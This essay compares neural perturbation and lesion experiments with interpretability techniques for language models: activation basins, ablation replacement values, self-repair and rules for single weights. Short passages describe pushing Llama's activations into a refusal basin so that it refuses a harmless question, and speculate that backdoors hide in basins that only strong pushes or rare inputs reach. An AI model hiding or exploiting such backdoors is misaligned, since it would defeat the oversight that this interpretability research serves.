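In related experiments, Mulholland's group stimulated the cortex with patterns of light that matched places where its spontaneous activity rose and fell together. For comparison, they used patterns with similar spatial statistics that did not line up with those places. The matched patterns evoked stronger responses that resembled the light more closely. Rózsa, Cagnol and Antolík (2026), in *Iso-orientation bias of layer 2/3 connections*, reproduced this in a detailed simulation of V1. The correlation between light and response was 0.80 for matched patterns and 0.71 for unmatched ones.

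In the simulation, long-range connections favour cells that prefer similar orientations. When Rózsa and colleagues removed this bias, the correlation for matched patterns fell to 0.75, so the bias accounts for a little over half of the difference. However, they built the model mainly from measurements in adult cats and macaques, whereas the ferrets were only a few weeks old.

The simulated cortex also changed what the input represented. For all 16 patterns analysed, the response favoured a narrower range of orientations than the light had driven. For example, if the light mostly drove cells preferring horizontal stripes, those cells would make up even more of the response. If real V1 works this way, a weak response to stimulating an arbitrary group of cells may only mean that the group doesn't match the wiring.

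### Large disturbances that leave a movement unchanged

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) studied disturbances during a movement. Monkeys waited for a signal and then reached for a target. In two of the monkeys, the researchers used light to excite cells in the motor and premotor cortex for 200 milliseconds at various points in the task.

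The light shifted the recorded activity by more than the distance between any two states in normal reaches, but the hand's path did not change, and activity soon returned to normal after the light went off. The only effect on behaviour was a slightly slower start when the light reached the premotor cortex just as the signal appeared.

The shift was the same for every reach direction, so the states for different reaches stayed as far apart as before. To explain why the shift faded so quickly, O'Shea and colleagues built a network of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units and fitted it to normal reaches. The activity that controlled the reach had only one dimension for every hundred units. Stimulating random excitatory units first raised both excitatory and inhibitory activity. The two then largely cancelled, and the remaining change lay almost entirely outside the dimensions that controlled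 the reach, as random changes generally do when those dimensions are few.

On this account, the circuit had little to correct because the light hardly changed the part of the activity that mattered. This resembles a harmless divergence in an artificial network, where later layers do not respond to what the experimenter has added.

Electrical stimulation in two other monkeys visibly changed the hand's course in some sessions, mostly when the researchers stimulated the primary motor cortex during a reach. An experimenter with only the light results might have concluded that the motor cortex contributes little to reaching. The current shifted activity as the light had done, but it also pulled the states for different reaches towards one another, an effect that lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. In the primary motor cortex, the strength of this pull explained about 63% of the variation between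 sessions in how much the hand's velocity changed. The size of the overall shift did not predict the change.

In most sessions, the network fitted to normal reaches also predicted how activity within the reach-related dimensions changed in the 200 milliseconds after the current stopped. This is probably the best evidence that an artificial disturbance can reveal normal computation, because activity followed its usual rules even when it started far from its usual states.

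O'Shea (2022), in *Electrical but not optogenetic stimulation drives nonlinear contraction of neural states*, suggested that a simple shift in activity could also strongly affect behaviour if aimed at the dimensions that control the movement, but those dimensions are hard to identify. The light had moved activity more than chance would predict along the directions that vary most in normal reaches, yet the hand still followed its usual path. The fact that activity naturally varies a lot along a direction was therefore not enough to show that the reach depended on it.

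### Ordinary-looking activity that changes behaviour

In the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation, stimulation has had almost the opposite result. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) genetically tagged cells that were active during a particular experience, making them sensitive to light. Weeks later, they stimulated the tagged cells with 4 or 10 pulses of light per second.

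If the light simply controlled the tagged cells, they should have become more active while the untagged cells did not change. In mice running for food on a circular track, 22% of tagged cells and 19% of untagged cells became more active, which is no clear difference. In mice whose heads were held still, the proportions differed, at 67% of tagged cells and 32% of untagged cells.

Many hippocampal cells fire mainly when the animal is in a certain place, and those places did not change during stimulation. Pairs of cells that had tended to fire together generally continued to do so. The correlation between pairs' co-firing before and during stimulation was 0.48, so individual pairs could still have changed considerably. Overall, the activity looked much like normal activity on the track.

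In a separate test, Jou and colleagues trained mice to avoid part of an arena where they received shocks, and tagged the cells that were active during the avoidance. Two weeks later, the researchers put them in a similar arena where they had never received shocks and did not normally avoid any area. When the researchers turned on the light, the seven mice tended to avoid the part that corresponded to the shock zone. Six mice with cells tagged in the harmless arena did not, and neither did four whose tagged cells lacked the light-sensitive protein.

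The researchers conclude that the light brought back a stored pattern instead of imposing a new one. This is plausible, but the recordings came from mice on the track or with their heads held still, so they don't show what the hippocampus was doing when the avoidance returned.

This stimulation seems to have brought back specific content, unlike the replayed run in V1. The most likely reason is that Jou's group stimulated cells selected by the mouse's own experience, while the light that imitated a run drove cells indiscriminately. Someone who doesn't know what normally activates a unit can't use this method to choose which other units to activate with it.

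### Basins around a language model's activations

Research on error correction in language models grew out of a simple test of how a model responds between two natural states. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved gradually from one to the other:

d(t) = ‖F(A) − F(A + t(B − A))‖

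A and B are the two activations, t runs from 0 to 1, and F gives the activation after the last layer. For unrelated prompts, d hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off again. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions, where a small disturbance makes little difference to the output.

The regions come from training. In models with random weights, d rose almost in a straight line, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. The regions also seem to follow meaning to some extent. When two prompts differed only in whether they ended with "mist" or "dust", d changed smoothly, as if both were in the same region. Janiak and colleagues found similar results in most model families they tried, but not in Google's Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B, using rotations instead of straight lines.

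Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used the same kind of rotation but continued it around a full circle. At each angle θ, they passed the rotated activation c(θ) through one or more layers, f, and measured how much its length grew:

growth(θ) = ‖f(c(θ))‖ / ‖c(θ)‖

They also measured speed, which is how fast f(c(θ)) moves as the angle θ changes. Where the speed is low, the layers squeeze neighbouring activations together, which reduces the effect of a disturbance. A basin is a stretch of the circle where growth or speed is lower than on either side.

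In several experiments, the researchers removed all the text before the chosen token except the marker that starts every sequence. They kept this marker because some models, especially Llama, behave strangely without it. Removing the context is close to probing with no input, although the activations came from real text. The growth curves looked similar when the researchers left the context in.

Natural activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B lay in basins of modest growth at most layers. The researchers then tried artificial activations. Those with a natural length but a random direction fell outside the basins. Others, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same averages and correlations as natural activations, fell inside. However, their lengths grew less, and a simple threshold on growth could often tell them from natural ones:

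| Model | AUROC at the best layer | At layer 1 | At the last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.851 | 0.555 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.742 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.765 | 0.478 |

The models therefore process natural activations differently from artificial ones that match them on standard statistics, but the difference is clearer in some layers than in others. In the last layer tested, the threshold separated the two kinds of activation no better than chance for Qwen and barely better than chance for Llama.

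At many layers, the artificial activations became shorter. This is surprising because a layer adds its result, r, to the activation:

‖x + r‖² = ‖x‖² + 2(x · r) + ‖r‖²

Adding a layer's output r to the activation x produces a shorter vector only if x · r is less than −½‖r‖², so r must point partly against x. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random r would be almost perpendicular to x and would make it slightly longer. The layers must therefore have been removing part of the artificial activation. As the activation passed through more layers, its growth gradually approached the natural rate.

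Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. They have good evidence that the layers change the artificial activation, but growth is a single number, so an activation could come to grow at the normal rate without representing anything that fits the text.

A second test suggests this concern is real. A circle through two natural activations usually had a stretch of high speed between them, which the researchers call a barrier, so the layers were pushing the two apart. Pairs of Gaussian activations generally had no barrier and lay in the same basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from Gaussian ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984. Artificial activations may therefore reach a region that looks natural but lack the differences that separate one natural state from another.

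### What remains of a disturbance

A disturbance may be detectable even when the model's answers are normal. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one sentence. They did this by adding random noise or by using dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. They then asked each model which sentence they had disturbed.

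When the disturbance was strong enough, every model located it correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Each model had a range of strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer simple questions about the sentences correctly more than 95% of the time, so the models were not just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. For most models, Fornasiere and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that they were choosing the less probable sentence.

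Unlike injected concepts, these disturbances have no meaning that could steer a model towards the right answer. The models located the disturbance slightly better when the researchers applied it only in the first third of the layers, so the remaining layers had not removed every sign of it. Later tokens in the prompt could also have picked up the difference through attention before those layers corrected it.

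Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, discuss an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues used light to make single neurons in the cortex fire and recorded the cells around them. A decoder could identify which neuron had fired from the surrounding activity much more easily when light had caused the spikes than when they had occurred naturally. The activity that followed light-driven spikes also grew with the number of spikes at a different rate than the activity that followed natural ones.

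Farrell and Toyoizumi suggest that driven spikes are usually "off-dynamics", meaning they depart from the paths that activity normally follows over time. A state could then be natural on its own but occur at an unnatural moment. Checks that compare a single state with a collection of natural ones, including most checks used on language models, would miss this.

### Correction over time and over layers

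In the cortex, the same cells and connections act on a disturbance repeatedly. Firing also tends to die down when nothing sustains it, so an experimenter can turn off the light and watch the circuit recover. While the light is on, the circuit has to counteract a continuous disturbance.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to correct a disturbed activation, because each layer acts only once at each position in the text. In a model with 32 layers, a disturbance added after layer 2 passes through 30 more layers, while one added after layer 30 passes through only two. The disturbance stays in the residual stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it. An intervention near the end of a model may therefore have a large effect simply because few layers remain to correct it. Correction by later layers also complicates ablation, since later parts of the model can make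 up for a part that an experimenter has removed.

A language model has something like time when it writes an answer, because each new token can draw on the activations of earlier ones. This can help the model recover, since most of the original text is still undisturbed, much as the untouched side of the premotor cortex still held the plan. But it can also spread an error, because later tokens also draw on the disturbed activation.

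### A natural state with the wrong content

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along a direction that distinguishes refusing a request from complying with it. The model's activations were in the complying basin when it answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the refusing basin when it refused to explain how to poison someone.

The researchers then asked about the sky again and pushed the model's activations into the refusal basin at only the first token of the answer. The model refused the harmless question, and its activations at later tokens mostly stayed in that basin. This intervention met the standard of natural activity even though refusing was the wrong response, because the model had reached a state that it enters on real prompts and then behaved as it normally does there.

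Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the experimenter wants to know. It is a good result for someone studying what the refusal state does, because the model evidently went on to use that state in its normal way, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model handles questions about the sky. It also doesn't show what would normally put the model into the refusal basin, which the researchers knew only from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

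In a larger experiment, the researchers used the basins to steer Llama 3.1 8B. They pushed activations from English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength of each push so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, the most likely next token was non-Chinese in 6.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and suggests that the basins affect what the model does. But the score depended only on the script of the next token, so a Chinese word that made no sense would still have counted as a success.

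Researchers can check the content only if they know what it should be. Shih and colleagues knew because their models tracked a hidden state under known rules, and Fermino de Oliveira's group had recorded real runs to compare with the replay. Researchers have no such comparison for a unit whose inputs are unknown.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a search like Mack and Turner's could find new basins without any data. A backdoor might have its own basin that ordinary text never enters. A small push to the network's activity on an ordinary prompt would then fade as the layers corrected it, leaving the backdoor hidden, but a stronger push might reach the basin and trigger the backdoor's behaviour.

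## What removing a unit shows about its function

Removing a part tests whether a system depends on it, which activating the part can't show. But removal also changes the rest of the system. Neighbouring cells may become more active, other parts may compensate for the loss, or an area that nobody touched may stop working. So if a mouse can't detect a picture while its visual cortex is silenced, the visual cortex isn't necessarily what normally does the detecting.

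### Why driving inhibitory cells can make them less active

Experimenters often silence a patch of cortex by using light to excite its inhibitory cells, which suppress the excitatory cells around them. In much of the cortex, the inhibitory cells can become less active while the light is on, even though the light excites them.

This paradoxical effect occurs in an inhibition-stabilised network, where excitatory cells excite one another so strongly that only inhibition prevents their activity from running away. A simple model has one firing rate for each type of cell:

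E = 2E − I + 5

I = 3E − I + g

E and I are the excitatory and inhibitory rates after activity has settled. The 2 is how strongly excitatory cells excite one another, and the 3 is how strongly they excite inhibitory cells. The excitatory cells receive an outside input of 5, and the inhibitory cells receive g.

With g at 2, E is 8 and I is 13. Suppose the light raises g to 5. The inhibitory cells first fire more and suppress the excitatory cells. Because the excitatory cells depend on one another, their rate falls a long way, from 8 to 5, and the inhibitory cells lose 9 units of excitation. They gain 3 units from the light and 3 from weaker inhibition of one another, so their rate falls by 3, from 13 to 10.

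| Excitation among excitatory cells | Input to inhibitory cells (g) | E | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (2) | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Strong (2) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Weak (0.5) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weak (0.5) | 5 | 1.25 | 4.4 |

When excitatory cells excite one another only weakly, the inhibitory cells respond to the light as expected.

Taking input away from the inhibitory cells is just as misleading. In the strong network, lowering g from 2 to 0 raises I from 13 to 15, so an experimenter who tried to silence these cells a little would find them more active. Silencing them completely would let E grow without limit, because nothing else restrains it.

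Whether a cell type behaves in this way can depend on what the animal sees and does. Cammarata, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral state and stimulus strength regulate the role of somatostatin interneurons*, used a drug to block part of the excitatory input to somatostatin cells in mouse V1. When the mice stood still and looked at faint stripes, these cells responded less, as expected. With stripes at full contrast, their average response did not change significantly, because a growing minority of the cells responded more strongly. In running mice, the drug did not reduce the response even to faint stripes. The researchers' model suggests that parvalbumin cells alone can stabilise V1 when input is weak, but that somatostatin cells are also needed when input is strong. A test in front of a grey screen would probably not have revealed the somatostatin cells' role in stabilising V1.

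### Side effects on neighbouring cells

Silencing excitatory cells can also make their neighbours more active. The silenced cells stop driving nearby inhibitory cells, which then stop suppressing other cells. Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, measured such effects in two monkeys that were trying to detect faint stripes. Light reduced the firing of excitatory V1 cells near its source by about a quarter. About 300 micrometres away, the researchers found 214 cells or small groups of cells whose firing changed at one or more contrasts:

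| Change during silencing | Share |
|---|---|
| Less active at every contrast | 42.5% |
| More active at low contrast, less active at high contrast | 28.5% |
| Less active at low contrast, more active at high contrast | 20.1% |
| More active at every contrast | 8.9% |

Stray light can't explain these changes, because the suppressed cells at the distant site took about 93 milliseconds to respond, compared with 31 milliseconds for cells next to the light.

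Silencing did not change the distant cells' activity when the screen was blank, so an experimenter who tested only a blank screen would have concluded that it affected only its target. The side effects also mattered for behaviour. The monkeys performed consistently worse only when overall activity fell at both sites, and the effect on performance varied when the distant cells responded in mixed ways.

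In the hippocampus, silencing some cells can bring out a different pattern of activity. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues silenced the 6% of cells in one region that had been active in the place where mice received cocaine. Previously quiet cells became active, and the mice afterwards lost their preference for the place. The review attributes this loss to the mice associating the new pattern with the place instead of the old one, rather than to the silenced cells having held the preference.

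### Skills that survive a lesion but not sudden silencing

Suddenly silencing one brain area can also disable another some distance away. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five rats, the rats became much worse at the task. Yet rats whose motor cortex the laboratory had permanently destroyed could still do the task when they returned to it 5 to 10 days later.

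The researchers noticed the discrepancy by chance, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Team member Bence Ölveczky accidentally damaged part of a rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, and decided to destroy that part to see whether the effect would be the same.

To find the cause, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuit is better understood. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds' songs became as shapeless as those of birds without an HVC. But birds sang normally two days after the researchers destroyed their Nif. Neither these birds nor the rats had practised in the meantime, so they can't have relearned the skill.

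Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with nearly complete damage, HVC's activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The pattern of that activity during song took two to three days to return to normal, and the song took about as long. HVC could evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input. In a simulation, HVC recovered when its neurons gradually became easier to excite, but they can't exclude other mechanisms.

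An area is permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the area's activity but gets no essential information from it. An instructive area supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for a finch's established song, and the motor cortex for a rat's established lever sequence, but young finches need Nif to learn a song, and rats need the motor cortex to learn the sequence.

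In the small network with the AND unit, h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), x₁ is a permissive input when it is always 1, because h then copies x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 stops the copying completely, even though x₁ never varied and so carried no information. Changing the bias from −1 to 0 would then restore the copying, much as HVC's neurons may have adjusted to the loss of Nif.

Recovery after a lesion doesn't prove that an area was permissive, because another area may have taken over its job. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tried to separate these possibilities in 13 mice that had learned to detect faint visual patterns:

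1. Silencing V1 with light on some trials made the mice much worse at the task.
2. The researchers then silenced V1 throughout every session for six days. By the first full day, the mice had largely recovered.
3. When the researchers went back to silencing V1 on a third of trials, the deficit returned within the first session.

If V1 had been only permissive and other areas had adjusted to its absence, brief silencing should no longer have had an effect in the last stage. The researchers conclude that V1 is instructive and that mice use it by default, though other areas can replace it. But the light removed only about three quarters of V1's activity, so the mice might have learned to use the remainder.

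### The value that replaces a missing activation

A trained network's weights stay fixed during a test, so its later layers can't adjust over several days as HVC did. The replacement value therefore has to do as little damage of its own as possible. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the unit carried about the input, from spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training, so an ablation should measure only the effect of deletion.

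Researchers usually replace a unit's activation with zero (zero ablation), an average (mean ablation) or a value sampled from another input (resample ablation). Causal scrubbing is a selective version of resample ablation. Li and Janson propose a fourth method, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average over a set of inputs.

The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

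where M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L measures the difference. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds this constant by starting from the average and adjusting it for up to 1,000 steps on examples of the task.

Only zero ablation gets its replacement value without a set of inputs. The AND unit shows how much the choice can matter. If x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips and y = 2h, then h is 1 a quarter of the time and its average is 0.25:

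| Replacement for h | Average change in y when h was 0 | Average change in y when h was 1 | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean (0.25) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Resampled value | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Optimal constant (0) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

These figures don't account for the direction of the change. The best constant also depends on the measure of damage. If the experimenter squares each change before averaging, the best constant is the mean, which scores 0.75, compared with 1 for zero and 1.5 for resampling.

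Taking the mean from the wrong inputs changes the result again. The mean is 0.5 over data in which x₁ is always 1. Replacing the unit's value with 0.5 on the coin-flip inputs changes y by 1 every time, so the unit's apparent importance rises from 0.75 to 1, even though the unit and the test inputs are the same.

Zero is a good replacement in this example because the unit is usually at zero, but many parts of a language model are not. Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the sentences where the model must choose between two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Since the optimal constant contains no information about the current sentence either, the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

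The choice of value also affects whether a permissive unit looks important. In the example where x₁ is always 1, its average is 1, so mean ablation changes nothing and correctly shows that x₁ supplies no information. Zero ablation stops the network from working, which makes x₁ look important. A researcher without the usual inputs can still use zero ablation, but can't use the average to tell a permissive unit from an instructive one.

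Setting an activation to zero can even strengthen the signal it was meant to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. They describe any replacement value v as a dose, which can be written as

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

where a is the unit's normal activation on the current statement and m is the midpoint of its activations on the pair. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit the other statement's activation.

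Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, so the neuron's signal, its deviation from the midpoint, is +2 on the true statement and −2 on the false one. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is 4 below the midpoint. This reverses and doubles the signal on the true statement (a dose of −2), but doubles it without reversing it on the false statement (a dose of +2). Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs.

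### Other parts that cover for the loss

Even with a good replacement value, an ablation can underestimate a unit's importance because other parts of the network compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, as described in *The Hydra Effect*. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with outputs from other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some later blocks of neurons had been lowering the answer's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, the practice of switching off random parts of a network during training to make it robust.

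Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect after removing single attention heads, using ordinary training text. They compared the change in the correct word's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that score:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from the final rescaling step, because removing a head usually shortens the model's last internal vector and rescaling then amplifies what remains.

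Later studies have identified the source of the repair more precisely. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

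A backup can be impossible to find by removing one part at a time. Suppose that a main unit p is normally 1 and that the output is

y = p + ReLU(1 − p)

where the second term is the backup. Normally, y is 1 + 0 = 1. Without the main unit, it is 0 + 1 = 1, and without the backup it is still 1. Only removing both lowers it to 0. Two single ablations would therefore suggest that neither part matters.

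Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring the effect of removing each head before and after they remove the main heads, then ranking the heads by how much this effect grows. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads with similar overall effects, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced. The method works only if the researcher already knows which main heads to remove.

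Ahmad and colleagues argue that "repair" is often a misleading name, because nothing needs to react to the damage. Suppose a unit adds 1 to the correct answer's score and a later unit always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, leaving a total of 0.6. Removing the first unit lowers the score by 0.6 instead of 1, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.4, although the later unit's rule has not changed.

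They call such a later unit a counterweight. To test this idea in four language models, they varied the dose to the main units for judging whether statements are true. A part that switched on only after damage should respond suddenly at some dose, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the dose. Of 81 later directions, 68 changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of those behaved as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses to doses in between fairly well. But they tested only one main task and chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

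The name-copying circuit gave a similar result. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed the proportional rule, all as counterweights. This is compatible with the backups that Gong and colleagues describe. A head can have almost no net effect at the normal dose because two influences on it cancel, and its effect can then grow as one of them weakens.

Repair also grows with the damage in larger models. In GPT-2 XL with ten heads removed, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured a total repair of 0.97, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more to the answer. The rest came from the final rescaling and from heads that normally suppress the answer suppressing it less. The paper also found repair when the heads were kept but their weights were stored at low precision, so the effect isn't limited to zero ablation.

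The brain has a close parallel to backup heads. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, animals that permanently lose one of these areas have only temporary problems, but losing both causes lasting ones. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports an immediate change after silencing a monkey's motor cortex, with premotor activity changing on both sides of the brain as soon as the movement problems appeared.

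A brain can recover a behavior without restoring the original mechanism. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes how songbirds regained their learned song after researchers permanently silenced inhibitory cells in HVC, although neural activity returned only partly to normal.

So removing a unit can make it look more or less important than it is. Suddenly silencing Nif made it look essential to a song that birds could sing without it, while removing the three name-copying heads made them look almost unimportant.

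### Transistors that seem to belong to one game

A repeatable deficit can still give the wrong idea of what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. The simulation includes all 3,510 of the chip's main transistors and can run the original games. The researchers treated three games as the chip's behaviours, removed transistors and checked which games still worked. Removing some transistors stopped only one game, so those transistors looked specific to that game.

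No transistor in this chip is for a particular game. Virtually the same processor ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and its transistors carry out basic operations that any program can use. A transistor may look specific to one game because the other two don't need the operation it belongs to. The deficit is real, but the label "needed for this game and not for the other two" depends on the choice of games as well as on the transistor, and adding a fourth game might have changed it.

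The researchers knew every connection in the chip and could run it as often as they liked, so neither missing data nor noise explains the mistake. They had only three behaviours to compare, and none corresponded to the operations the transistors perform.

### Describing single weights by where they matter

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights in language models without choosing a few behaviours in advance. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text and looked for the places where its predictions changed most. Another language model then wrote a rule, as a short program, to describe what those places had in common. For one weight in a model trained on Python code, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

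To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in error / increase in error with the weight removed everywhere)

Recovery is the share of the added error that restoring the weight removes. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the model's error by 10, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 1, recovery is 0.9. The researchers then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover very little. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

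Two of the models were sparse transformers, in which training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero. The other two were ordinary dense models. The results cover only weights that are not zero:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
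| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, but under its strictest test the rates are 15.0% and 9.6%. That test had the largest effect on the dense models, eliminating nearly all of their apparent successes. In Pythia-70m, more than half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of text sample.

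The rules can give more detail than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model seemed to detect digits, but its nine incoming weights mattered for different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. Another neuron seemed to detect verbs of speaking. Some of its weights responded to words like "said" and "whispered", while others reduced its activity for words like "thought" and "believed".

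Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes once it is active. Their new text also came from the same source as the original, so the study doesn't show whether the rules hold for inputs from other sources.

They didn't have the Python model's training data either, so they used a public collection of code. To check that it was a reasonable substitute, they measured how well the model predicted it. The model's average error was 2.34 on this code, compared with 3.70 on simple stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. Researchers without a model's training text can use the same check to choose between collections, but it wouldn't reveal a rare kind of input missing from all of them.

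### Results on inputs that are not the usual ones

Small changes to the test inputs can determine how severe a deficit appears. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes experiments in which animals had to tell rising tones from falling ones. Removing the auditory cortex severely impaired them when both tones covered the same range of frequencies. When the ranges overlapped only partly, the test still appeared to measure the same ability, but the impairment was mild because the animals could listen for the first or last frequency and ignore the direction.

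If zero ablation changes the output on an unfamiliar input, the researcher learns that the unit's activity can affect the output and that the unit was active on that input, since setting a zero to zero changes nothing. A change under mean ablation doesn't show that the unit was active. When both of the AND unit's inputs are 0, h is also 0, but replacing it with its coin-flip average of 0.25 changes y from 0 to 0.5.

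Neither result shows that the system relies on the unit in ordinary use. The unfamiliar input may have activated a normally silent unit, or the unit may be permissive.

If removing a unit causes no deficit, the result is harder to interpret. The unit may have been inactive, a backup may have replaced it, or the test may not have required what the unit does. Removing suspected backups at the same time can rule out the second explanation, but a researcher can rule out inactivity only by finding an input that activates the unit.

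A researcher who knows how much of ordinary use the test inputs represent can at least set limits. Suppose that they represent a share c of it, and that the ablation matters on a share s of the test inputs. The share of all ordinary inputs on which it matters must then lie between

c × s and c × s + (1 − c)

If a test represents 95% of ordinary use and ablating a unit never matters in the test, the ablation can matter on at most 5% of ordinary inputs. If the share of ordinary use that the test represents is unknown, the upper limit is 100%.

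Even a very low limit may not be reassuring, because the few inputs outside the test may include a backdoor's trigger.
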